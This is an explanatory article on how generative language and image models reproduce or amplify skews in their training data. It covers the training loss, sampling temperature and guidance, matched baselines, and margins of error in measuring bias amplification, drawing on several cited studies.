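# How generative models amplify distortions in their training data

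## What a generative model copies from its data, and what counts as amplification

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other material after training on a large collection of existing examples. ChatGPT runs on generative models of language; Stable Diffusion, an image generator, turns a written description (the prompt) into a picture. A model learns to imitate its examples, so it picks up both their content and their proportions, such as how often one word follows another, how often a watch in a photograph shows a given time, and how many documents mention a given fact. These proportions make up the training distribution. The data has a skew when one of them differs from the proportion somebody wants, whether the standard is the world, human writing or a chosen target. A model trained on skewed data produces skewed output and, more surprisingly, the output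 is often more skewed than the data.

Chatbots asked for a story with no further instructions often name a character Elias. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four language models and found the name in 26.5% of them. Per word of text, it was about 900 times as common as in contemporary novels.

Models get facts wrong in a different way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

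Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 image generators to draw three clocks in a row, using a prompt that named no time. In 67% of the pictures, all three clocks showed ten past ten, though a few models rarely drew that time.

Each case stands for a kind of distortion. Elias belongs to an overrepresented style, meaning a word, phrase or plot that turns up far more often than it should. The birthday is an underrepresented fact: the data mentions it once or twice, or never, and the model fills the gap with something plausible. The ten-past-ten watch is an unmarked correlation, which is a pair of features that occur together in the data although no caption, label or instruction names the link. Advertisers have photographed watches in that pose for decades, and a caption like "steel watch on a leather strap" gives no hint of it. (Cazzaniga considers such photographs the plausible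 origin of the habit but did not test this.)

### How the models learn

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a training program runs the model over a very large corpus, compares its probabilities with the actual next token, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token, averaged over the corpus. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 0.5 adds a loss of 0.69, and one given 0.01 adds 4.6. The total loss for a passage is the sum of its tokens' losses. The loss measures only how well the model's probabilities match the text, not truth or variety.

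Many current image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, set out the standard recipe. The training program takes an image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises, so the early steps leave the picture almost intact and the last ones leave only noise. A neural network receives the noisy image, the step number and usually the caption, and learns to predict the noise ε. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted noise a little at a time, typically in a thousand steps in the original method.

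A network that makes its best guess about noise can still generate images in the same proportions as its training data, rather than averages of them. Suppose every training image is a single pixel, light (+1) in 70% of cases and dark (−1) in 30%. When noise completely hides the image, the best estimate of the clean pixel is the average, 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, a light grey. As the noise is removed, the remaining value indicates one shade more clearly, and the estimate moves towards +1 or −1. With a perfect network and small enough steps, 70% of the random starting points end up light and 30% end up dark, as in the training data.

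### The later stages

Few people use a model straight out of pretraining (a "base model"). The training that follows is easiest to see in Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers released the data and intermediate versions from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on another 100 billion chosen to improve code, mathematics and general knowledge, and then on long documents. These three stages took about 47 days for the larger model, and the later stages took about nine.

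In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns by imitation, but from a smaller set of chosen example answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a model trained on a given text, points out that the loss is still next-token prediction.

Preference training makes a model more likely to give answers that people prefer or a scoring model rates highly. One version uses reinforcement learning and a reward model, a second model trained to score answers as human raters would. Another version, direct preference optimization, uses pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a reward model. Olmo 3's developers added a round of reinforcement learning in which a program checks answers to tasks like mathematics against fixed rules.

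Sampling is the step that turns a trained model's probabilities into a text or picture. Its settings include a language model's temperature and an image generator's guidance scale. A temperature below 1 makes likely outputs more likely and unlikely ones less likely. A higher guidance scale makes the image follow the prompt more closely.

### Why a perfect imitator would not amplify

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, ask why a model trained to fit its data would exaggerate the data's biases instead of matching them.

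Suppose that 70% of comparable texts in the corpus continue in one way and 30% in another, and that the model gives the commoner continuation a probability q. Its average loss on these texts is

L(q) = −(0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q))

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero when 0.7(1 − q) = 0.3q, that is, at q = 0.7. The loss is 0.611 there, compared with 0.693 for an even split, q = 0.5. Exaggerating the skew raises the loss to 0.765 at q = 0.9, 1.389 at q = 0.99 and infinity at q = 1, because the 30% of texts that go the other way incur a very high loss. So a perfectly trained model reproduces the skew without enlarging it.

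The result depends on the choice of loss. If the data split 70/30 between two continuations and training counted only correct guesses, a model that always picked the more common one would be right 70% of the time. A model that matched the proportions would be right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so training would turn the 70/30 split into 100/0.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of how close real models come to the ideal, by testing a related property, calibration. The researchers drew 50 answers to each question, grouped the answers with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if, among the questions on which its confidence is 70%, its most common answer is right 70% of the time. Across more than 650 evaluations, on models of half a billion to 72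 billion parameters, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Many models with later training were not, and most of those were overconfident. In the one lineage where the researchers could compare training stages, the base model and its supervised fine-tuned version were fairly well calibrated, but the version after direct preference optimization was much worse.

Kalai and colleagues' explanation follows the same logic as the 70/30 calculation. If a base model gave its top answer 70% probability on questions where that answer was right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability to other answers would lower the loss, and pretraining should already have made so simple an improvement. They reach a similar conclusion with calculus. When a model's probabilities are miscalibrated in their sense, some small change to the model would still lower the loss, so training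 has not reached a minimum.

A model can be calibrated without reproducing the distribution of its training data. Suppose the true rate of a continuation is 90% in half of the contexts and 50% in the other half, and a model gives it 70% everywhere. The model is calibrated on average but wrong in every context. The experiments therefore make it plausible that base models approximately reproduce their data's distribution, but they don't prove that any particular skew is reproduced unchanged.

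### Where amplification can enter

For a model to exceed its data, something has to depart from this ideal. There are five main candidates:

- The prompt may be unlike the contexts in the training data, so that the model's answer rests on texts that resemble the prompt only loosely.
- Sampling may favour likely outputs; at the extreme, a program that always takes the most probable token turns a 70/30 split into 100/0 without any change to the model.
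- A later stage of training may reward something other than imitation, such as the approval of raters, in which case the minimum at q = 0.7 no longer applies.
- The data may hold too few examples of a pattern, or the model may have too little capacity, for the model to learn the right proportion in the first place.
- The training data may include the outputs of earlier models, along with whatever distortions those models had.

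Lack of capacity is the least intuitive of these, and Kalai and colleagues illustrate it with trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s and predict each word from the two words before it. Such a model must give "her mind" and "his mind" the same probabilities after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If the corpus contains more of "his", the model will get the pronoun wrong in most such sentences about women, even though the corpus nearly always has it right.

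None of these departures has to increase a skew. Roos and colleagues held the training of image models fixed and varied only the sampling settings. The output could be less skewed than the data at low guidance scales and was more skewed at high ones. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that each stage of a language model's training could amplify, preserve or dampen a bias, and that the mechanism differs by stage.

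### Three questions that are easy to confuse

When a model's output is skewed, we can ask whether it differs from the world, whether it reproduces a skew in the training data, and whether it is more skewed than that data. Each question needs different evidence.

Comparing a model's output with the world requires outside statistics but no access to the training data. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares four generations of Stable Diffusion with US workforce figures and reports that they underrepresent women in various occupations by 20 to 46 percentage points on average. Such a gap may matter a great deal to the people who use the pictures, but it does not show whether the model enlarged a skew in its training data or reproduced one. Roos and colleagues warn against using the term "bias amplification" on such evidence.

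A model reproduces a pattern when its output shows the pattern at the same rate as comparable training data, and amplifies it when the output is more skewed than that data in the same direction. The data must be comparable because the 70/30 calculation holds for each context separately, not for the corpus as a whole. The fair standard is therefore a matched baseline, which is the rate of the pattern in the part of the training data that resembles the prompt.

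Suppose half of all pet cats are tabbies, but tabbies appear in 70% of the training photographs whose captions resemble the prompt "a photo of a cat".

| Tabbies in the output | Compared with the world (50%) | Compared with the matched baseline (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same | Less skewed than the data |
| 60% | Different | Less skewed than the data |
| 70% | Different | Reproduction |
| 90% | Different | Amplification |

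Even specialists sometimes misjudge what counts as amplification. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of bias in image generators, defines amplification relative to the training data. Its example is a model that showed women in 10% of its images of engineers, compared with 25% in the training images. But Seshadri and colleagues, who produced those figures, also found that the share was 10% in training images whose captions, like the prompt, did not mention gender. Relative to those images, the model reproduced the imbalance without amplifying it.

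The evidence goes further for some of the opening cases than for others. The name Elias is far more common in the generated stories than in human fiction, and Hamilton and Mimno found that it is also rare in Olmo 3's training data, so copying alone cannot explain its frequency. In the birthday case, sources that give the correct date all give the same one, while the model gave three other dates. A fact that is only rare in the data can be missing from the output entirely. The generated watches show ten past ten more often than real clocks do, since real clocks spend no more time at that minute than at any other. But we don't know whether the generators also show it more often than their training photographs do, because nobody has tallied the hand positions in those photographs.

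If a model only reproduces a skew in its data, developers can address it by changing the data, but if the model amplifies the skew, correcting the data may not be enough, and they also need to look at training or sampling. Biderman and colleagues list a case of this among the field's open problems. If a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession at the rate in US labour statistics, matching the training images to that rate is not enough, and no current training method reliably achieves the result.

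## Measuring whether a model's outputs exceed its data

The standard way to measure amplification comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), a study in which a program was trained to label photographs with the activity they show and the person doing it. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training photographs, but the program labelled only 16% of the cooks in new photographs as men. The paper's abstract describes this as a disparity that grows from 33% to 68%. Those figures are the gap between women's share and men's, which was roughly 67% minus 33% in the training data and 84% minus 16% in the predictions. Women's share itself rose by about 17 percentage points.

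Cooking was an extreme case. Across 212 activities, the average amplification was 5.0 points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. Amplification was larger, averaging 7.2 points, for activities where one gender made up over 70% of the training examples.

These results concern classifiers and don't carry over directly to generators. Each test photograph shows a man or a woman, so there is a right answer, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score. If the photograph is unclear, the best guess is the more common gender. A classifier that always makes the best guess will therefore exaggerate a skew in the data, whereas a perfect generator would reproduce it.

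Zhao and colleagues could also assume that their test set of photographs had the same make-up as their training set. The prompts people type into an image generator may not match its training data in this way, so researchers have to work out which training examples each prompt resembles.

### The steps of a measurement

1. Choose an attribute that people can recognise in both outputs and training examples, such as whether the engineer in a picture looks like a woman.
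2. Find the training examples that resemble the prompt, and calculate how many have the attribute. This is the matched baseline.
3. Generate many outputs, using several wordings of the prompt.
4. Label the outputs and the training examples with the same classifier, and discard unclear cases by the same rule.
5. Compare the two rates.
6. Estimate how much of the difference could come from sampling and from the classifier's mistakes.

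Seshadri and colleagues measured this in Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose training images and captions were public at the time. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images from each of four prompts, which asked for a photo of the person's face, a portrait photo, a photo of the person smiling and a photo of the person at work. For the first comparison, they randomly selected 500 training images for each occupation from those whose captions named it.

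They labelled gender in both sets using CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, with the phrases "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man". They dropped pictures that didn't show exactly one face and pictures for which CLIP's confidence was below 90%. Seven people also labelled 200 of the images, and CLIP's label matched the majority's 98% of the time.

The formula for amplification is

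A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. A is positive if the output is further from an even split than the data (amplification), zero if the two are equally far (reproduction), and negative if the output is less skewed.

In the engineer example, where women make up 10% of the output, A = |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 15 points against all the training images, but |10 − 50| − |10 − 50| = 0 against those whose captions don't mention gender. In the detailed results for engineers, however, women make up 20.6% of the training sample and between 0% and 2.6% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, depending on the prompt. Even at 2.6%, amplification is 7.4 points against a 10% baseline.

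The formula is misleading when the skew changes direction. Women made up 65.2% of supervisors in the training images but only 18.3% of those generated with the "face" prompt. The formula would give 16.5 points of amplification, although the skew has reversed. Seshadri and colleagues left such cases out of their averages. The skew reversed under all four prompts for nine of the 62 occupations.

### How the choice of training images changes the result

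Average amplification was 12.57 points when the baseline was all captions that named the occupation. But 59.5% of those captions also indicated gender, through a word like "female", a pronoun or a first name, while none of the prompts did.

Captions mention gender more often when it is unexpected, presumably because their writers leave out what readers would assume. Captions indicated gender for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Women made up 17.6% of the mechanics in the training images. At those rates, removing the captions that indicate gender leaves about 56 women and 577 men of every 1,000 mechanics, so women's share falls to about 9%. A prompt that says only "mechanic" resembles the remaining captions, so 9% is a fairer baseline than 17.6%.

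Removing such captions for every occupation reduced average amplification to 8.66 points. Captions also differ from prompts in other ways. Given a prompt for "a president", Stable Diffusion tended to draw a national leader, while the training captions also covered company presidents and a basketball team's president of operations. Seshadri and colleagues therefore converted captions and prompts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and picked the 500 captions nearest to each prompt. This method alone reduced the average to 6.76 points, and the two methods together reduced it to 4.35.

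| Training captions in the baseline | Average | Face | Portrait | Smiling | At work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 | 10.77 | 11.68 |
| Those without gender indicators | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 | 7.09 | 7.49 |
| Those nearest to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 | 5.58 | 5.27 |
| Nearest, without gender indicators | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 | 3.06 | 4.05 |

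They then removed the mismatch entirely by using the training captions as prompts, and average amplification fell to 0.68 points. This average understates the model's tendency to amplify, because a caption that says "woman" nearly always produces a picture of a woman. For captions without gender indicators, amplification was 2.05 points, and it was 2.49 when the researchers paraphrased the captions first, so memorised captions are unlikely to explain the low figures.

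Nobody has fully explained the remaining 4.35 points. The remainder was statistically distinguishable from zero for the "portrait" and "at work" prompts, but not for "face" and "smiling". The prompts may still differ from the captions in subtler ways. Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP to encode its prompts, and CLIP's training data is not public. The researchers kept the guidance scale at its default of 7.5, so the sampling settings may also have contributed.

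A study that uses a single prompt could find that a model reduces, amplifies or reverses a skew in its data, depending only on the prompt's wording. Women made up 29.2% of the attorneys in the unmatched training sample. The "face" prompt produced 42.8% women, which is less skewed than the data. The "portrait" prompt produced 9.4%, which is 19.8 points of amplification, and the "at work" prompt produced 65.1%, which reverses the skew.

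### Sampling error

A rate based on a limited number of outputs is an estimate. If a share p of n independent outputs has the attribute, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 10% of 500 images, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/500) = 0.026, or 2.6 points. *Newer Is Not Fairer* used 100 images for each occupation and model, which gives a margin of up to 9.8 points. That sample is large enough to establish the gap of 30 to 47 points the paper found between women's share of scientists in US statistics and in the generated images, but too small to establish a gap of five points.

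The baseline has a margin of error too, and matching widens it by leaving fewer examples. In Seshadri and colleagues' first sample, an average of only 202 of the 500 training captions per occupation had no gender indicators. A baseline of 10% measured on 202 images has a margin of 4.1 points, so the margin for the difference between output and baseline is √(2.6² + 4.1²) = 4.9 points. Samples of this size can't reliably show three points of amplification for a single occupation, although an average over many occupations can.

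Detecting rare outputs takes larger samples than detecting common ones. An output with a true rate of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 tries. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, repeatedly asked language models how likely a traveller was to choose each of 300 US airports. The most likely destinations settled quickly, and most of the remaining variation was among unlikely ones. For travellers from Indianapolis, the smallest Llama model gave 29 destinations in one answer and 100 different destinations across 20 answers.

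Taking more samples from a model makes the estimate for that model more precise, but another training run on the same data might give a different result. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared ten language models that differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made during training. On a test of stereotypes, overall scores varied by 3.94 points between models, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44. A modest difference between one model's outputs and its data may therefore be due to chance in that training run.

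### Classifier error

Suppose 10% of the pictures show women, and a classifier mislabels 5% of women as men and 5% of men as women. Correctly labeled women make up 9.5% of the pictures and mislabeled men another 4.5%, so the measured share of women is 14%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the classic correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

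Here it gives (14 − 5)/(95 − 5) = 10%. The two error rates must come from human-labelled examples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the classifier is weak. If the classifier is right only 60% of the time in each direction, the denominator is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, accounts for this by resampling both the model's outputs and the human-labelled examples when estimating uncertainty.

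A classifier with the same error rates on the outputs and the training data makes amplification look smaller. With 5% errors each way, it measures true rates of 10% in the outputs and 25% in the data as 14% and 27.5%, so a difference of 15 points shrinks to 13.5. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on generative models for drug discovery, derives the general rule that the difference shrinks by a factor equal to the denominator of the correction, which is 0.9 here.

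Unequal error rates are more dangerous because they can create a difference where none exists. If the classifier labels real photographs perfectly but mislabels 5% of the women and 5% of the men in generated images, two sets that are both 10% women will seem to differ by four percentage points. The safest check is to have people label a sample from each set.

### Recent measurements on image generators

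Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, avoided the problem of matching captions to prompts by training image generators that take no prompts and use no guidance. They trained the generators on two collections with labelled attributes, one of celebrity faces and one of clothes, then ran the same classifier on 10,000 generated images and on real images held back from training. For clear-cut attributes, the rates in the generated and real images differed by an average of 0.71 percentage points for faces and 0.98 for clothes. For attributes that lie on a spectrum, the average differences were at least 3.25 points for faces and 4.73 for clothes.

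The larger differences partly reflect where the classifier's threshold falls among its scores. Suppose it scores how large a nose looks, the scores follow a bell curve, and the threshold for "large" is in the middle. If the generated noses score a tenth of a standard deviation higher, the share classified as large rises by about 4 percentage points. For an attribute such as glasses, the scores might instead form two separate clusters, one on each side of the threshold and each centred three standard deviations from it. The same shift would then change the share by only about 0.05 points.

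Zhang and colleagues counted changes in either direction, so their averages include skews that shrank. Still, the small differences for clear-cut attributes suggest that a well-trained generator, used without prompts or guidance, comes close to reproducing the proportions in its data. Their smaller diffusion model made slightly worse images than the large one, but its attribute rates differed much more from those in the data, which fits the idea that too little capacity can distort proportions.

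Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) worked on a far larger scale in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, using automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people detected in a public collection of captioned images. For each of thousands of words for people, such as "sailor", they calculated women's share of the images whose captions contained the word, then compared it with women's share of the pictures generated by two early versions of Stable Diffusion. A linear fit explained about 64% of the variation in the models' output.

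This shows that the models' skews largely follow the data's, but it doesn't measure amplification. If a model doubled every skew, turning 60% women into 70% and 40% into 30%, a straight line would still fit its output perfectly. The comparison also departs from the procedure. Its baseline includes captions that indicate gender, it uses different classifiers for the training and generated images, and the models were trained on parts of a larger collection, which the researchers expected to be similar to the baseline data.

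### Recent measurements on language models

For text, the closest thing to a matched baseline is to give the model the opening of a passage from its own training data. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) took openings of three to five tokens and compared the next few tokens in the corpus with those the model generated. It measured variety as an effective number of distinct outputs, calculated from entropy. In the simplest version, two equally frequent outputs count as 2, a 70/30 split as 1.84, and a 90/10 split as 1.38.

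For the language model OLMo, the corpus scored 339 and the model 297, even with tokens drawn from the model's unadjusted probabilities. Two older open models, Pythia and GPT-Neo, showed smaller gaps in the same direction (263 against 242, and 260 against 239). These models therefore fall short of the perfect imitator, although the experiment covers only a few tokens at a time and the score doesn't show which continuations became too common.

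Without a matched baseline, measured amplification can be very large. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, compared how often 24 stylistic features appeared in the output of 13 models and in a broad sample of documents. Headings were on average about 169 times as common in the output. Mahapatra attributes much of this to a difference in context, because training data contains documents of every kind while people mostly ask chatbots for explanations. If 0.5% of all documents had headings but 50% of written explanations did, a model that reproduced its data exactly would use headings in its explanations 100 times as often as they appear in the whole corpus. A fair test would compare the model's explanations with those in the corpus, just as a fair test of the "mechanic" prompt uses captions that don't mention gender.

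### When the training data is secret

Most commercial developers don't publish their training data, which makes strong claims about amplification in their models hard to support. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) write that studies typically find larger biases in models than in the training data or in people, but that researchers did nearly all of this work without access to the training data. Without that access, researchers can show that a model is more biased than human participants, but not that it is more biased than the text it learned from. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji ask developers to disclose their data sources, keep older models available, and give researchers access to versions from each stage of training.

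Until then, researchers can study open models, whose data and intermediate versions are public. Yahia and colleagues tested OLMo 2 and Pythia on pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" instead of "lazy". The more strongly the words of the stereotyped sentence were associated in a model's own corpus, relative to those of the other sentence, the more the model tended to favour the stereotype. The link appeared within the first 2,000 training steps, and in OLMo 2 it lasted through the later stages. Work on open models can show where a skew comes from and test for amplification directly, but it can't prove that a closed model, trained on other data by other methods, behaves the same way.

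Researchers can compare any model's output, including a closed model's, with a corpus of human writing. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compares text from several language models with a similar human corpus. The phrase "a testament to the" occurs 163 times per million words in the models' text and never in the human corpus. This shows that the models overuse the phrase relative to human writing, but not that they use it more than their training data does. According to the paper, later training often includes text written by other models. If the phrase is common in that text, a model that uses it often may be reproducing its data.

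The reference corpus also needs to match the genre of the model's output. *Antislop* (2025) reports that the name "Elara" is about 85,500 times as common in stories by Google's Gemma 3 as in human text, but its human baseline for single words is their frequency in general text rather than in fiction.

A third option is to compare versions of the same model. The phrase "a testament to the" is rare or absent in base models, which suggests it comes from a later stage of training. Comparisons between generations are harder to interpret, because the data, model size and training methods may all change at once. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares older base models with newer models that have had further training, and compares each group with human news writing from the same period. This controls for changes in how people write, but it can't separate the effect of the further training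 from the other changes between generations.

Outsiders can so far measure only the skew in the outputs of the latest commercial image generators. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) examined 2,400 hand-labelled images from models including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro, and found biased depictions more often in comics and storyboards than in single photos. Comics in the training data may be more stereotyped than photographs, or the models may exaggerate more when they draw comics. Determining which would require examining the training data.

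## Testing whether sampling settings cause the excess

When a model's outputs are more skewed than comparable training data, the sampling settings are the easiest cause to check, because changing them needs no retraining. The test is to keep the model, prompts and labelling method fixed, change one setting at a time, and measure the skew again. If the excess disappears at neutral settings, the usual settings caused it. If it remains, either the model's own probabilities are too skewed or the training data used for comparison was a poor match.

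### Temperature and truncation

A language model gives each possible next token i a probability pᵢ. Before drawing a token, the sampling program can adjust these probabilities with a temperature T:

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

The program raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then divides by the total so they add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so a 70/30 split becomes 0.49 to 0.09, and dividing by 0.58 gives about 84/16. Programs treat T = 0 as a special case and always take the most likely token, which is called "greedy" sampling.

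| Temperature | An option at 70% (against one at 30%) | An option at 5% (against one at 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 19% |
| 1 | 70% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature suppresses rare options the most. At T = 0.5, an option that should turn up once in 20 answers turns up about once in 360, so a user who asks a few dozen times will probably not see it.

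Truncated sampling restricts the draw to the most likely tokens. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), a study of how language models play a game that rewards unpredictability, describes the two common versions, top-k and top-p. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.7, a 70/30 split becomes 100/0, because the first option reaches the threshold alone. If p is 0.9, both options stay and the split is unchanged. Truncation at 0.9 changes the distribution more when there are several unlikely options. For example, a 60/30/6/4 split becomes 67/33/0/0.

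The neutral settings for text are a temperature of 1 and no truncation, so that the program draws from the model's own probabilities. Temperatures above 1 are less useful for diagnosis because they flatten any distribution, including one that matches the data perfectly. A skew that shrinks at T = 1.5 could therefore have any cause.

### One token at a time

The 70/30 arithmetic is exact for single-token answers. Longer answers are less predictable because the program applies the temperature to each token separately rather than to the whole answer.

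Suppose a model invents names for characters. It produces "Anna Berg" 40% of the time and "Maria" with one of three equally likely surnames the other 60%, so each full name starting with "Maria" has a probability of 20%. At T = 0.5, the first names have weights of 0.4² = 0.16 for Anna and 0.6² = 0.36 for Maria, which give probabilities of 31% and 69%. Lowering the temperature has therefore made "Anna Berg" rarer, even though it was the most common full name. Greedy decoding would never produce it, because "Maria" is the more likely first name.

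Applying the same temperature to whole names has the opposite effect. "Anna Berg" gets a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, and each of the three Marias gets 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.12. Anna's share therefore rises from 40% to 57%.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) traces the difference to the order of two operations. Token-by-token sampling adds up the probabilities of everything that could follow "Maria" and then raises the sum to a power, while the other method raises the probability of each complete answer to the power before adding. The paper calls it a common misconception that the two methods are equivalent. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that they are equivalent for the last token of an answer. Ordinary programs work token by token because the other method requires a sum over every possible text, and there are far too many to compute.

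Small changes in probability also compound over a long text. If a stock passage appears only when the model picks the more common option in ten independent choices, each with a probability of 70%, it appears in 0.7¹⁰ = 3% of outputs. At T = 0.5, the probability for each choice rises to about 84%, and the passage appears in 18% of outputs. So the table above can't predict how much more often a phrase or plot will appear at a lower temperature. The only reliable way to find out is to generate texts at both settings and count how often it appears.

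### Guidance

Image generators have no direct equivalent of the next-token probability, but guidance can have a similar effect. During training, the program sometimes withholds the caption, so the network learns to predict the noise in an image both with a prompt and without one. During generation, the sampling program combines the two predictions:

guided noise = ε(prompt) + w × [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)]

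The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes, and the guidance scale w amplifies it. We follow the convention of Roos and colleagues, in which w = 0 means no guidance. In Stable Diffusion, a scale of 1 means no guidance, so its default of 7.5 corresponds to w = 6.5 here.

A rough rule for an attribute follows from the formula:

guided odds ≈ odds in the class × (odds in the class / odds in all images)^w

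Suppose an attribute appears in 90% of the images of a class and 50% of all images. Its odds are 9 to 1 in the class and 1 to 1 overall. At w = 1 the guided odds are 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or about 99%. If the attribute appeared in 90% of all images too, the bracket would equal 1 and guidance would not change its share. If it appeared in 95% of all images, its share in the class would fall from 90% to about 81%. Guidance thus exaggerates the attributes that distinguish a class from images overall, which may not be the most common attributes in the class.

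This rule is only a heuristic for what the sampler produces. It treats the attribute as if it were the only thing in a picture, and it assumes that combining the predictions at every step yields pictures from a single combined distribution. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, distinguish that combined distribution from the one the sampler actually generates, and the two need not match.

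Kim and colleagues' experiments nevertheless agree with the direction the rule predicts. They generated pictures of people in 25 occupations at low and high guidance, using four prompts for each. With FLUX.2, a recent image generator, higher guidance raised the share of women in an occupation's pictures if that share was above about 63% at low guidance, and lowered it otherwise. The rule predicts a turning point where an occupation's share of women matches the share in pictures made without a prompt, so Kim and colleagues concluded that the model's unprompted pictures lean female. They tested this by shifting the "no prompt" input towards "male", and the turning point moved to 50%.

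Across 33 occupations, the share of women in FLUX.2's pictures varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points as the guidance scale went from 1 (no guidance, in Kim and colleagues' convention) to 5. Most of the change came at the lower scales, so a test that compares only two high settings could miss it.

### The same model, below and above its data

Kim and colleagues measured how guidance changed the output, but they had no matched baseline from the training data. Roos and colleagues could compare the skew in the output with the skew in the training data because they trained small diffusion models on collections whose skew they knew.

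One collection was Biased MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Each digit is paired with a background colour, and a chosen share of the images follow the pairing. Roos and colleagues trained models on two-digit versions in which 90% or 99% of the images followed it, then varied the guidance scale. At low guidance with few sampling steps, a smaller share of the generated images followed the pairing than in the training data. At high guidance, a larger share did. The trained model was the same in both cases, so saying that it does or doesn't amplify would be meaningless without stating the settings.

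They used two digits because strong guidance had mixed effects in the ten-digit version. It amplified the colours of digits 0 to 5, weakened those of 6 to 8, and removed the colour of 9. The nines in the training data were grey, which is close to the average of the other colours. Guidance pushes pictures away from the average, so it pushed the nines away from grey.

The number of sampling steps also affected the skew. On the ten-digit version, with 90% of the training images following the pairing, the output was less skewed than the data when the sampler took few steps and more skewed when it took many. The step count had this effect only when the sampler added fresh random noise along the way. Adding more noise also increased the skew, although Roos and colleagues had expected it to produce more of the rare images. The noise affected the skew only in the middle of the process. Near the start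 the picture has no definite colour yet, and near the end only details remain.

They found a similar pattern on BFFHQ, a collection of faces in which most young people are women and most old people are men. With a sampler that adds noise, the generated faces followed this pairing less often than the training data when the sampler took few steps, and more often when it took many. A standard sampler without guidance produced no amplification at any number of steps. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the paper gives the share of faces in the data that follow the pairing as 95% in its text and 99.5% in two captions. If 97% of generated faces followed the pairing, that would be amplification by the first figure but a reduction by the second.

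The third experiment used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". As the number of steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell from about one picture in 20 to one in 77. Each figure came from at least 673 pictures, and the margin of error was below two percentage points. A score of image quality levelled off early while the share of men kept rising, so the extra steps increased the skew without noticeably improving the pictures.

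These figures show a change but not amplification, because Roos and colleagues did not estimate a matched baseline. That would have required matching captions, as Seshadri and colleagues did for an earlier version of the model.

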